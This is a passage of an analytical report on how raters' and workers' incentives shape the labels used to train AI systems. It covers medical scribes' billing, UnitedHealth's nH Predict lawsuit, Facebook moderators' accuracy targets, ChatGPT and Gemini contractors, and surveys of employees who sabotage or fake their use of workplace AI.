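That is only a possibility, because the billing studies document an incentive and an outcome but contain no evidence that doctors' edits or signatures trained the scribes. Vendors could produce the same outcome by designing their products to find billable details. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the missing experiment on raters' incentives, which here would compare scribes trained by salaried doctors with scribes trained by doctors who earn more when they bill more.

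The interests also differ from those at the travel company. A doctor and the hospital that employs her may both gain from a higher bill, in which case there is no rater-principal gap between them. The insurer pays, and sometimes the patient does. Neprash gives the example of a free preventive check-up that becomes a visit about a medical problem because the scribe recorded one. The patient may not learn of the change until the bill arrives.

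The price of scribes could strengthen the incentive. Neprash puts it at $300 to $500 per user each month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, which is more than the $3,044 in extra billing at UCSF. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, so a hospital may still earn more than it spends on scribes. If it doesn't, Neprash expects some organisations to press clinicians to see more patients, though UCSF did not require this.

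Scribes can make exaggerated billing easier to detect if the hospital keeps the recordings. Independent coders who gain nothing from the bill could listen to a random sample of visits and choose the billing level without seeing the notes. If their levels were consistently lower than those the doctors had billed, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration.

### Predicted lengths of stay

Insurers also use software to predict how much care a patient will need. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long someone should stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Staff who rated the software reportedly also faced pressure to agree with it.

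Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. Employees who missed the target risked discipline.

Such a target gives employees a reason to agree with the prediction, just as Prendergast's yes-men have a reason to agree with their manager's opinion, so the employees' agreement is little evidence that the prediction was right.

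If a company trained the tool on the resulting stays, the tool could reinforce its own errors. Suppose patients with a certain injury need 21 days on average and the tool predicts 17. Staff arrange for them to leave after 17 days, the records show stays of 17 days, and the retrained tool predicts 17 again, now with more data to support it. To discover the error, the company would need evidence other than length of stay, such as how often these patients returned to hospital. Neither the published reporting nor the court filings establish that naviHealth retrained nH Predict in this way.

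A lawsuit filed on behalf of patients in November 2023 brought wider attention to the target. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as one that helps patients and staff plan ahead. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, a physician reviews the patient's records and decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physician reviewers.

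This reply addresses who makes the final decision, but not how a case reaches the physician. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target has a reason to stop approving care around the predicted date and refer the case to the physician instead. The target could therefore affect which patients risk a denial, even if every physician judged the referred cases independently.

The 90 percent error rate that reports about the case often give for nH Predict is misleading. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the results of those two appeals are weak evidence about the other 998 denials. If so few patients appeal, appeals are probably a poor safeguard.

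A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the predictions alone.

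The lawsuit may not settle how the target affected employees. The court dismissed most of the original claims, leaving a dispute about whether the insurer broke a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over records of employees' pay and discipline, calling them irrelevant. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered it to produce what ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls an "expansive set of documents". But she refused the plaintiffs' requests for the tool's source code and for all employees' disciplinary records. Those disciplinary records might have shown whether the insurer punished people for disagreeing with a prediction.

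The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from September, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

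## Content moderation: moderators' decisions as training labels

Social media companies pay people to decide whether posts break their rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses these decisions to train its automated systems. Nobody has established a similar link for visit notes or coverage predictions. Facebook's contractors have also had a target for how often their decisions should match those of auditors, much as naviHealth's staff reportedly worked towards a predicted length of stay. It is less clear whether that target changed what the automated systems learned.

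### From a user's report to a label

Suppose a Facebook user reports a photo of a hand around someone's throat. According to Meta (2024), its software ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. If the software can't judge the photo on its own, the photo goes into a moderator's queue.

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), an investigation for The Verge, describes how posts were moderated at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator the article calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. He decided whether to remove each post and, if so, which rule it broke. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for a Cognizant auditor to review. Facebook's own employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions.

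Meta says it trains its technology on every decision its moderators make. Moderators also record the rule behind each removal, which improves the algorithms that search for harmful posts, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). These algorithms include classifiers, programs that predict whether a new post breaks a particular rule. A separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a moderator, as Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains. If Meta trained on all of Miguel's decisions, at least 96 percent of his labels came from decisions no auditor had seen.

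The parties involved want different things from the decision about the photo. Facebook, the principal, wants it to follow company policy at low cost. It has faced criticism for leaving up hate speech during the genocide in Myanmar and for removing a post that quoted the US Declaration of Independence. Cognizant wants to keep Facebook's business, and the moderator wants to keep a job that paid $28,800 a year in 2019. The user who reported the photo wants it removed, perhaps because it shows an assault or because he dislikes the person who posted it. The beneficiaries may disagree too, since the person who posted the photo wants it to stay up and the person in it may not.

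### What an accuracy score measures

Facebook set its contractors an accuracy target of 95 percent, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. A decision counted as accurate if the auditor agreed with it. Miguel objected that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. Cognizant's site in Phoenix was scoring about 92 percent at the time. The company's contract for its site in Tampa, Florida, required 98 percent, according to Packt Hub's summary of a later investigation by The Verge.

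A moderator is therefore safest making the decision she expects the auditor to make, as in Prendergast's model. Three former moderators told Newton that Facebook's rules did not explicitly cover erotic choking, so a team leader invented a rule that allowed images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Suppose the fingers in the throat photo don't press into the skin, but a moderator thinks Facebook would want the photo removed. If she expects the auditor to follow the team leader's rule, she protects her score by leaving the photo up. Her colleagues have the same incentive, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to allow such photos.

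The score also depended heavily on luck. With 55 audited decisions in a week, each disagreement lowered a moderator's score by almost two percentage points, and three put her below 95 percent. The table shows how often a moderator would fall below 95 percent if each audit had the same chance of agreement.

| Share of her decisions the auditor would agree with | Chance of scoring below 95% in a given week |
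|---|---|
| 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 97% | 23% |
| 99% | 2% |

A moderator whose auditor would agree with 97 percent of her decisions would still miss the target nearly one week in four, so even a moderator who does the job well has reason to guess what the auditor thinks.

Removing a post for the wrong reason also counted as an error. If a moderator and her auditor agree on 97 percent of removals, and on the reason for 97 percent of those, they agree on both only 94 percent of the time. When a post breaks two rules, she has to guess which one the auditor will choose, and Meta uses the reason she gives as a training label.

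Auditors had reasons to agree with moderators. A moderator could appeal when an auditor marked a decision as an error, which workers called "getting the point back", and some lobbied auditors directly despite a ban. One former auditor said moderators had confronted him in the parking lot five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling. Cognizant also employed the auditors whose reviews helped determine whether it met its own target. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where plants paid the auditors who reported on them. Facebook, however, limited the conflict of interest by checking the auditors.

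The contractor's interests could also keep Facebook from learning about gaps in its rules. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. A rule a team leader made up could then stay in use without Facebook ever approving it.

These accounts are better evidence of the incentive than of any misreporting. Miguel applied rules that made no sense to him, but he may have done so because he thought it was his job. Moderators also made honest mistakes because their instructions changed almost daily, and six said they had relied on outdated guidance that appeared at the top of an internal news feed. Newton spoke to only a dozen current and former employees before visiting the site, and a Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience.

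### Labels also depend on instructions and questions

Labels can reflect the interests of people other than the rater even when no one misreports. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies where workers labelled images for machine learning. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped the work, and that annotators had to use the categories those people imposed. Most people involved treated this as normal.

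Content moderators also apply categories that someone else chose. If the client is the principal and a worker follows its instructions faithfully, there is no rater-principal gap, even if the categories are bad for the people affected. The throat photo is different because the instruction came from the contractor. A moderator who follows it to protect her score contributes to a gap that Facebook may not know about.

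The wording of a question can change labels too. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same thing differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether it breaks a rule, even though the rule depends on those facts. Models trained on the factual labels made noticeably more errors when judging rule violations.

Some of what looks like conformity may instead come from the questions moderators are asked. A moderator who has to say whether fingers press into skin in a photo may answer no, and the company may record the photo as acceptable. If the company asked her directly whether the photo breaks the rule against violence, she might say yes. Her answers would then differ even if nobody scored them.

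A platform could test these explanations by showing moderators the same photos and asking half of them the factual question and half whether each photo breaks the rule. Within each half, it would score some moderators on agreement with an auditor and pay the others a fixed wage with no score. If only the question changed the labels, Balagopalan and colleagues' explanation would be enough. If scoring moved the labels towards the auditor's known habits, the incentive would also matter.

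### The case for rewarding agreement

Platforms have a good reason to reward agreement, because consistent enforcement is itself a goal. Two people who post the same photo should get the same decision, whichever moderator sees it. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* says the company periodically checks reviewers' decisions to make sure they apply its policies consistently. When announcing new moderation software, Meta (2026) argued that AI can help it apply human judgment more consistently across billions of posts.

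Miguel, for example, found the statement "Autistic people should be sterilized" offensive, but left it up because Facebook's policy at the time did not protect autistic people in the way it protected people of a particular race or gender. If moderators followed their own views instead of the policy, some would remove the statement and others would not, and users would not know the rules. In Coyne's terms, Facebook was using moderators to extend its designers' judgment, so it could reasonably ask them to set their own views aside.

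Consistency also makes bad rules easier to fix. If every moderator allows the statement, Facebook can change one policy, but if half remove it, the company first has to work out whether the policy is unclear or the moderators are ignoring it. Random disagreement among moderators would also make it harder for a classifier to learn from their decisions.

However, this defence depends on the auditor applying the platform's policy. If the auditor follows a rule that a team leader invented, moderators who agree with the auditor will consistently apply a rule the platform never chose. A platform could keep the benefits of consistency by letting moderators flag a decision they think is wrong without losing points. The moderator would still leave the throat photo up, but Facebook would learn that she disagreed and could exclude the photo from training until someone had reviewed the rule.

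### False reports

Users who dislike someone could also try to influence the outcome by agreeing to report her harmless posts as violations. According to Meta, the moderator's decision becomes the label, not the user's report. False reports would therefore affect training mainly by changing which posts moderators see and giving them more chances to make mistakes.

Suppose a group reports 1,000 harmless posts about a religious festival, and moderators wrongly remove 3 percent of them. The classifier gets 30 wrong labels and 970 correct ones, so the campaign might make it better at recognising such posts as harmless. If Meta trained only on the removals, the classifier would get only the 30 wrong labels, which would push it towards removing posts about the festival.

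Software that matches copies is easier to mislead. Meta keeps lists of content that it has found to break its rules, and usually removes new posts that are nearly identical. If one moderator wrongly adds a festival photo to a list, the software could remove every copy. Meta reviews an entry again if the number of appeals or other measures look abnormal, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

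According to the same report, ordinary users in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of illegal content in the first half of 2025, and Facebook removed or restricted content in response to 19 percent. It did so for 79 percent of the 401 notices from official "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise. That figure excludes another 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action.

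Facebook may reject a notice that isn't false, either because the user misunderstood the law or because Facebook made the wrong decision. A manager at the Phoenix site told Newton that people often report photos just because they don't want to see them. Meta acknowledges that when moderators spent most of their time on users' reports, they saw too many harmless posts, and many of their decisions did little to improve its technology.

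None of these figures separates coordinated false reports from honest ones, so we can't tell from them how much such campaigns affect training. Meta does limit one tactic, sending duplicate notices. People review all notices about illegal content, but Meta applies the original decision to duplicates rather than asking for a new one.

### What classifiers learn from moderators

Researchers have trained classifiers on moderators' decisions from Reddit, where each community sets its own rules. In 2019, Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues introduced Crossmod, an early example that learns across communities to assist moderators. Researchers have since examined how much standards differ between communities.

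*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained a separate model on each community's moderation data to find criteria missing from its written rules. Communities can share a rule such as "Be civil" but disagree about what breaks it, depending on their moderators, topic and users' expectations. A classifier can therefore learn moderators' unwritten standards. A rule about fingers and skin could enter a classifier this way even if no official policy contained it.

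*MoMoE* (2025) combines several specialised models to moderate communities they were not trained on. Specialists that had each learned from one community performed considerably better in some of these communities than in others. Specialists in particular kinds of rule violation performed well more consistently. This fits the idea that labels from one group of moderators partly reflect that group's standards.

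Neither study can show that incentives shaped those standards. Most of Reddit's moderators are volunteers, who don't risk losing a job if an auditor disagrees with them. An unwritten criterion may reflect what a community wants, what its moderators personally dislike or what is easiest to enforce.

Changes in how reviewers label posts can substantially alter a company's measurements of its own platform. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 percent to between 0.09 and 0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed this apparent increase of about half to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. These changes concerned instructions and procedures rather than rewards.

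Reviewers also help decide whether a new classifier is good enough to use. Before launching one, Meta records what it would have done to current posts and asks human reviewers to assess the results. This check, like a test on held-back ratings, may miss a bias the reviewers share with the people who labelled the training data.

### Fewer moderators, more software

Meta and TikTok now leave most removals to software. In the EU, automated systems made 81 percent of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. The share was 99 percent for spam but only 15 percent for bullying and harassment, where context matters more. Of the violating content TikTok acted on in the second half of 2025, its systems handled 93.8 percent without human review, according to Social Media Today.

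Meta announced in March 2026 that it would gradually deploy more advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by June, AI was doing half of the company's content review. Meta aimed to raise that share above 90 percent for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

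Moderators have lost jobs as a result. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed TikTok workers are contesting the cuts.

Meta's moderators may therefore have helped train their replacements, as in Gans and Landry's model. But they had little opportunity to hold back, since Meta recorded every decision and a moderator who deliberately made bad ones would lose points. Meta had more than 15,000 reviewers, according to its *Detecting violations*, so one person's resistance would also have made almost no difference.

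The new systems may depend less on contractors' labels. They use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and such models can apply a written policy directly. Meta says experts will train and evaluate its systems. This could reduce the influence of contractors' accuracy scores but would make the experts' judgments and incentives more important.

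*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian that Meta's moderation systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some moderation teams have shrunk by half. Meta replied that in its latest tests, its more advanced systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since systems that do better than people on average can still do worse in some languages. The 13 percent figure also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake.

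### Errors and appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest platforms' decisions and requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation. In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms overturned about 30 percent (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The table shows Facebook's figures for five types of violation in the first half of 2025.

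| Reason for removal | Share of removals made by software | Complaints | Posts restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |

Facebook restored 35 percent of contested posts overall. In this table, it reversed decisions more often in the two categories where software made nearly all the removals. Software may make more mistakes in those categories, or its mistakes may be easier to spot. A reviewer can quickly see that a photo contains no nudity, while two people may reasonably disagree about whether a joke is bullying.

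Restored posts are an imperfect measure of error. As with denied insurance claims, people with a strong case are more likely to complain, and Meta notes that some of the removals it reversed were not mistakes and that some mistakes stay uncorrected. When users instead asked Facebook to reconsider posts it had left up after a report, it removed only 10 percent of them.

By its broadest measure, Meta later reversed 4.1 percent of its automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was 10.7 percent in English, 23.1 percent in Italian and 24.7 percent in Maltese. No EU language had a rate below 5.9 percent, so the combined figure must include many other decisions that Meta rarely reverses.

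A similar problem affects Meta's global estimate that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of the content people produce. People produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items in a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. The estimate also compares mistakes with everything people post rather than with everything Meta removes.

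*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms had to report the accuracy of their automated systems, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules (precision) and the share of rule-breaking posts the systems caught (recall).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
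|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

High accuracy means little when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99.9 percent accurate. By Facebook's own figures, its software missed almost half of the violations even though its accuracy rounded to 100 percent.

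The recall figures may not be comparable either. TikTok's 93.8 percent equals the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. If TikTok reported that share as its recall, it left out every violation that neither its software nor its moderators found. Trujillo and colleagues also found that TikTok reported two totals for the moderation actions it took on its own initiative, about 259 million and 169 million, which should match.

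Outside reviewers provide a more independent check. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under the DSA, lets people in the EU challenge platforms' decisions, including decisions to leave harmful posts up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech and overturned the platform's decision in 70 percent of them, according to Courthouse News. The rate was 83 percent for TikTok, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube.

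The centre's chief executive said that in these cases, platforms had failed to enforce their own policies. That makes the result more useful than one that reflected disagreement about what the policies should be. But the 70 percent covers only disputes that people chose to pursue, so it doesn't estimate how often platforms wrongly leave up hate speech. The figures also don't show whether a moderator or a classifier made the original decision, or whether an accuracy score influenced it.

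### Which links the evidence covers

Moderators' accounts show the incentive at Facebook's contractors in 2019, and Meta's documents confirm that it trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions. The research on Reddit suggests that classifiers can learn moderators' unwritten standards. The appeal figures show mistakes that affected users.

The connections between these findings are inferences. No published study shows that moderators changed their labels to match an auditor, that Meta's classifiers learned a bias from such labels, or that this bias caused any of the mistakes users complained about. The conditions Newton described in 2019 may also no longer apply to the smaller workforce of 2026.

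Meta could test the link between moderators' accuracy scores and their labels with records it probably already has. It could compare periods before and after it changed a contractor's accuracy target but not the written rules, and check whether moderators' decisions on close calls moved towards what auditors usually decide. It could then train a separate classifier on the labels from each period, as in the missing experiment on raters' incentives, and have people outside the contractor compare the results.

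## What raters report: surveys, interviews and internal documents

The moderators who spoke to Newton described pressure to match an auditor's decisions. One contractor who has rated answers for several AI companies admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. Such public admissions are rare, and most of what raters and employees say about their own behaviour comes from anonymous interviews or from surveys by organisations with a stake in the results.

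### Contractors who rate chatbots

OpenAI's contractors read conversations from real ChatGPT users and rate the chatbot's replies, checking among other things that it doesn't flatter people too much. In September 2026, Cox reported on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents. According to one document, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Under another document's rules, contractors who review other people's work can't use AI, including Grammarly and translation software.

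Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job, which suggests they wanted to save effort rather than influence the model.

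Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The company and its contractors agree that some raters use AI, which makes the claim credible, but neither gave a rate. The number of dismissals would leave out anyone reviewers didn't catch. It may also include people who did nothing wrong, since OpenAI's reviewers are told that AI-detection software is unreliable and have to rely on their own judgment. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, according to The Star, so a handful of interviews can't show how common the practice is.

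The contractor who admitted to sabotage, a fourth person, told Cox that they had felt guilty about the work at first and now either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output. This is the most direct admission of misreporting by a rater, but it comes from one anonymous person. Of the four motives in the economic models, this rater's motive is closest to the wish to steer the result, though they wanted a worse model rather than one that suited their own tastes.

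The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The formula that turns choices into rewards mostly supports this. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. If one rater in 100 always does the opposite of what a careful rater would do, the better answer still wins 79.4 percent of comparisons, and the reward gap shrinks by less than 3 percent. If one in 10 does this, the gap shrinks by about a quarter. But on a specialist project with only two raters, one saboteur would cancel out the other's ratings. A company that used gold questions would probably notice, because such a rater would fail most of them.

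### Unclear standards and short time limits

Many raters describe conditions that make careful work difficult. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Half said the requirements for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36 percent called them very unclear. About 69 percent had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

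Pay can give raters a reason to keep to these estimates. A worker at Telus, one of the companies that employ raters, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would still get paid for five. At $14 an hour, about what Telus workers in the report earned, that would cut the effective wage to $7 an hour. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

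More than 60 percent of workers said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third said they did so every week. If conscientious raters skip the longest answers, the ratings of those answers will come mainly from people willing to rush. The developer would still receive a full set of ratings and might not notice that the raters of long answers had been less careful.

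The effect of unclear standards is harder to predict. Vagueness might reduce the conformity in Prendergast's model, but it also gives a worker a reason to repeat whatever passed review last time. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers advised people in this position to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. If reviewers keep marking down correct answers and nobody overrules them, experts will learn to avoid those answers.

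The percentages in TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* describe the 160 people who responded and may not hold for data workers in general. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Participants read in the introduction that the results would inform policy and support groups that build workers' power. AWU-CWA is a union that organises some of these workers, so it has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. The report also contains small errors, such as calling 31 percent "nearly a quarter". The accounts of time limits are more convincing than the percentages, because workers at several companies described similar rules in detail.

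### Google's raters

Some of those workers rate Google's products through contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. One recalled a meeting in which the person in charge of Google rating projects told staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because the contractor had not yet secured the project. Like Cognizant's managers, this contractor passed the pressure to please a client on to its raters.

Google used to encourage raters who didn't understand a specialised answer to pass it to someone with the right expertise. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. Under the new instructions, even a well-paid rater without medical training might give a high score to a well-written answer that recommends the wrong treatment. Unless Google records which parts the rater understood, a reward model could learn from the score as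 if it covered the whole answer.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, told the news outlet More Perfect Union that raters who didn't know something were instructed to ask Gemini, Google's own AI model, because independent research took too long. OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for similar behaviour.

It is unclear from Lauzon's account whether this instruction came from Google. If it did, a rater who followed it was doing what Google asked, even if the data got worse. If GlobalLogic gave it to finish more tasks, without telling Google, the contractor's own interests were influencing the ratings Google received. In either case, Gemini may repeat a mistake when a rater asks it to check one of its own answers. If the rater then approves the answer, training would reinforce the mistake.

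### What counts as sabotage

Office employees can also affect what an AI system learns, since some companies train on how employees use their tools. The best-known figure on their resistance comes from Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses. In April 2026 it announced that 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of Gen Z employees, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

The research firm Workplace Intelligence ran the survey in December 2025 and January 2026, questioning 1,200 executives and 1,200 other people. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* makes clear that the 29 percent refers only to the second group, so it represents about 350 people. They worked in non-technical jobs and already used AI at work, so those who said they refused to use AI must have refused only some of the time or only some tools.

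Writer's examples of sabotage are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro also lists opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. Some of these acts have little to do with resisting AI. An employee who pastes a confidential spreadsheet into a public chatbot may create a security risk, but she is probably doing it because she finds AI useful.

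Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35 percent of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. That is more than the 29 percent who admitted to sabotage of any kind, even though Writer lists entering such information as an example of sabotage. Some employees must have done it without counting it as sabotage, so the 29 percent figure seems to depend partly on how people understood the question.

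Writer's announcement and online summary don't give the share of employees who deliberately lowered the quality of their work or tampered with performance measures. News reports describe the first act differently. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes employees producing poor work to make AI look less effective. *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won’t Take Their Job* (Wilkins) describes them using poor AI output without fixing it. If a company trained its AI on employees' behaviour, these two acts would have opposite effects.

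| What the employee does | Likely effect on the training data |
|---|---|
| Uses an unapproved tool | The company has no record of the work |
| Refuses to use the company's tool | The company gets no ratings from this employee |
| Sends poor AI output without fixing it | A poor draft counts as a good one |
| Makes the AI look worse than it is | A good draft counts as a poor one |

Writer's 2025 survey comes closest to giving a figure for the more serious acts. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025) reports that one in 10 employees had tampered with performance measures, deliberately produced poor output, refused to use AI tools or refused AI training. The Star's *Survey* reports the same figure but leaves out the refusals, which makes the result look more alarming. If the one in 10 covers all four acts together, as the wording suggests,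 the share who tampered or deliberately produced poor output could be much smaller. The small fall in total sabotage from 31 to 29 percent isn't evidence of a trend, because the 2025 survey covered 800 US employees and the later one also covered other countries.

Writer has a commercial reason to publish these figures, because companies that worry about unapproved tools are potential customers for an approved one. It advertises its product's financial returns on the same page as the survey results. Writer calls Workplace Intelligence independent, but Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents Writer as a client. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists Australia among the countries surveyed, while the press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries instead. These are reasons to be cautious about Writer's choice to call what employees reported sabotage, though they don't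 show that the employees' answers were false. Charles Radclyffe, a software company founder, told ITPro that what companies call sabotage is often a rational response to how they introduce AI.

The most common reason for sabotage was fear of losing a job, but only 30 percent of those who admitted to sabotage gave it, or about 9 percent of all employees surveyed. Others mentioned security problems or said AI added to their workload. Independent evidence suggests that fear of job loss is widespread. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

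### Pressure to look enthusiastic

Employees may also have reasons to make AI look better than it is. In Writer's survey, 77 percent of executives said they would not consider promoting employees who refused to become proficient in AI, and 60 percent planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use it. An employee who knows this has a reason to be seen using the company's tools, whether or not they help.

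Some workers seem to exaggerate how much they use AI or how much it helps them. In a June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 US workers, 13 percent admitted to faking AI use by appearing to use a tool while doing the task by hand (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them.

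Suppose the travel company's managers rank support workers by how many AI drafts they use. A worker who would rather write her own reply may send the draft, and the company will record a success for the AI. If she opens the draft but types a better reply from scratch, the company may wrongly credit the AI with her work. A colleague who fears for his job might reject good drafts. These errors might cancel out in the company's total acceptance rate, but if the two workers handle different kinds of cases, the system will learn to be too confident in some and not confident enough in others.

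In the Software Finder survey, half of workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 percent gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. Workers in the same economy, and perhaps the same office, report pressures in both directions. A company can't tell from the number of accepted drafts which pressure is stronger.

### What workers could withhold

Academic research gives better evidence on whether people hold back data when they learn what it is for. Gans and Landry report that in a 2026 survey by Cullen, Li and Li, 91 percent of full-time US workers named at least one step they could take to limit the data their employer records about their work. The most common choices were communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation. The 91 percent figure does not show how many workers have taken such steps.

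This shows that workers can hold back information, but not that they have. Almost anyone who writes notes at work could write shorter ones. Even a record of shorter notes would not prove that someone was protecting their job, because workers also leave out details for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

In *Labor as Capital*, the same economists, Cullen, Li and Li (2025), describe an experiment with 1,039 employed US workers recruited through Prolific. All of them watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only a randomly chosen group learned that companies can train AI on data from monitoring employees. That group said they were more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to withhold documentation. Among people with useful work information in private messages or AI chats, the informed group was about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer.

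Nothing was at stake in these answers, and people may not follow through. A later version of the study offered 971 people $10 to share their past survey responses, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Among those who had learned about AI training, 41 percent turned down the money, compared with 25 percent of the others. With about 485 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 10 and 22 percentage points.

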